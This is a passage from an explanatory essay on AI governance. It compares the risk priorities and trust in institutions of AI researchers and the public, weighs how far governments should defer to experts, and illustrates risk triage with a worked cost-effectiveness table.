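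The mandatory standards explicitly covered bioweapons and loss of control, which few people would want to leave unregulated. The respondents also came from online panels that people choose to join. Support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the wording, so it is clearer that a majority supports oversight than how large that majority is.

Researchers and the public agree most clearly that governments should regulate AI more. Many in both groups also want companies to ask permission before training on public data. The two groups may now also be closer on the pace of development, since more than half of the researchers in the survey reported in November 2026 favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

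American policy doesn't closely follow voters' order either. Most voters want the government to protect workers, but Congress has created no retraining programme for people who lose their jobs to AI. Most prefer required review, but the president's June order set up a voluntary scheme. Voters can still influence policy when AI affects them locally. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger about data centres helped Democrats. Few researchers in the UCL survey, however, had named environmental harm as their main worry.

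### Whom researchers trust to govern AI

In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, researchers rated how much they trusted various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public's interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal of trust). Non-governmental scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations scored highest, above 2. The EU scored 1.98, higher than the UN. National governments scored relatively low, and armed forces lower still.

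Among companies, researchers placed relatively high trust in OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft, and trusted Facebook least of the American companies. OpenAI had only recently stopped being a pure non-profit, so its score may be a poor guide to researchers' opinion of it now. In the 2024 Pew survey, McClain and colleagues found that 60% of university experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts in private business.

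Researchers put most trust in organisations that have little enforcement power. A scientific association can publish standards, but it can't fine a company or inspect an army. The UN can do more only if its members agree, and the vetoes at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons show how hard it is to get that agreement. Researchers who want international control of AI therefore still need the consent of national governments they distrust.

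### Should governments defer to researchers?

The best argument for deferring to researchers is that they can notice a danger before it harms anyone. Zhang and colleagues compare AI researchers to the scientists who helped shape rules on nuclear weapons and on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, and governments agreed to limit them in 1987. Governments that waited for voters to notice the damage would have acted much later.

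Spotting a risk early is easier than ranking it correctly, though. AI researchers who rank extinction against fraud have no measurement comparable to the ozone readings that CFC researchers could take. Researchers also disagree about the order. A government that deferred to the UCL respondents would start with malicious use and misuse, while one that deferred to the Delphi panel's specialists would give more weight to dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power.

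Many of the most important questions also fall outside AI research. Someone who designs language models may know better than an economist which office tasks AI will soon do, but not what will happen to wages afterwards. A researcher may understand how a targeting system makes mistakes without knowing how soldiers use it under pressure. Governments should therefore give researchers' views more weight on what AI systems can do than on how societies will respond.

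Researchers may also have a financial stake in the answer. In the Pew survey, 76% of experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that experts might play down risks that their own work creates, though they acknowledge that voters might be exaggerating instead. People who study catastrophic risks may have the opposite incentive, because they need funders to take those risks seriously. These incentives are a reason to check researchers' arguments, but not to ignore them.

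Surveys of AI researchers also over-represent men and people in rich countries. Men made up 91% of Zhang and colleagues' respondents and 99 of the 118 experts who finished Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey. This can affect the results. In the Pew survey, 63% of male experts thought AI would be good for the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 36% of female experts. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would fall from 56% to about 50%. Reweighting can correct for gender, but it can't add the views of people in countries where hardly anyone was invited.

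The most fundamental objection is that technical knowledge cannot settle how to rank harms. Suppose two researchers agree that one AI policy would prevent 100 deaths and another would stop the government from tracking ten million people. They could still disagree about which to adopt first if one cares more about saving lives and the other about liberty. Citizens have as much right as researchers to make that choice.

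Tran and colleagues borrow a distinction from studies of science policy between an "issue advocate", who uses evidence to argue for one policy, and an "honest broker", who uses it to widen the range of choices. As honest brokers, AI researchers would explain how a harm could happen, how likely it is and what different policies might achieve. Elected politicians would then decide how much each harm matters. This seems better than letting researchers set the order, but politicians answer only to their own voters, and some of the people most at risk from military AI or foreign surveillance live in other countries. Researchers can at least make sure that the list of risks includes those facing these people.

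### When a smaller risk should come first

A government deciding what to do first has to consider how far each risk can be reduced, so even a perfect ranking of risks wouldn't be enough. *Brainrot* (2026) compares choosing policy priorities to triage, in which doctors decide whom to treat first. A doctor with one hour might treat a patient she can save before one with worse injuries whom she can hardly help.

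Suppose a government has $1 billion to spend on one of two invented risks.

| | Expected loss | Share of the loss that $1 billion would prevent | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | $100 billion | 2% | $2 billion |
| Risk B | $20 billion | 25% | $5 billion |

Risk A is five times as large, but the government's first billion would do more good if spent on risk B. The better choice can change as the government spends more. The first billion would leave $15 billion of expected loss from B, and a second billion might prevent only 5% of that, or $0.75 billion. If so, the government should spend its second billion on A.

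The order also depends on estimates that are hard to make. If $1 billion could prevent 6% of the loss from A instead of 2%, A would come first from the start. For most AI risks, nobody knows such percentages with any precision, and the Delphi panel's estimates of what mitigation might achieve are too vague to supply them. When so little is known, funding research on a large risk can be worthwhile even if no current policy would reduce it much, because the research may raise the achievable reduction from 2% to 6%.

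Governments could also misuse this reasoning by treating their own unwillingness to act as a fixed obstacle. Limits on autonomous weapons look hard to achieve partly because Russia and the United States oppose binding rules. A smaller country might reasonably conclude that its diplomats could do more good elsewhere. Russia and the United States can't reasonably conclude the same, because they could make limits much easier to achieve by changing their own votes.
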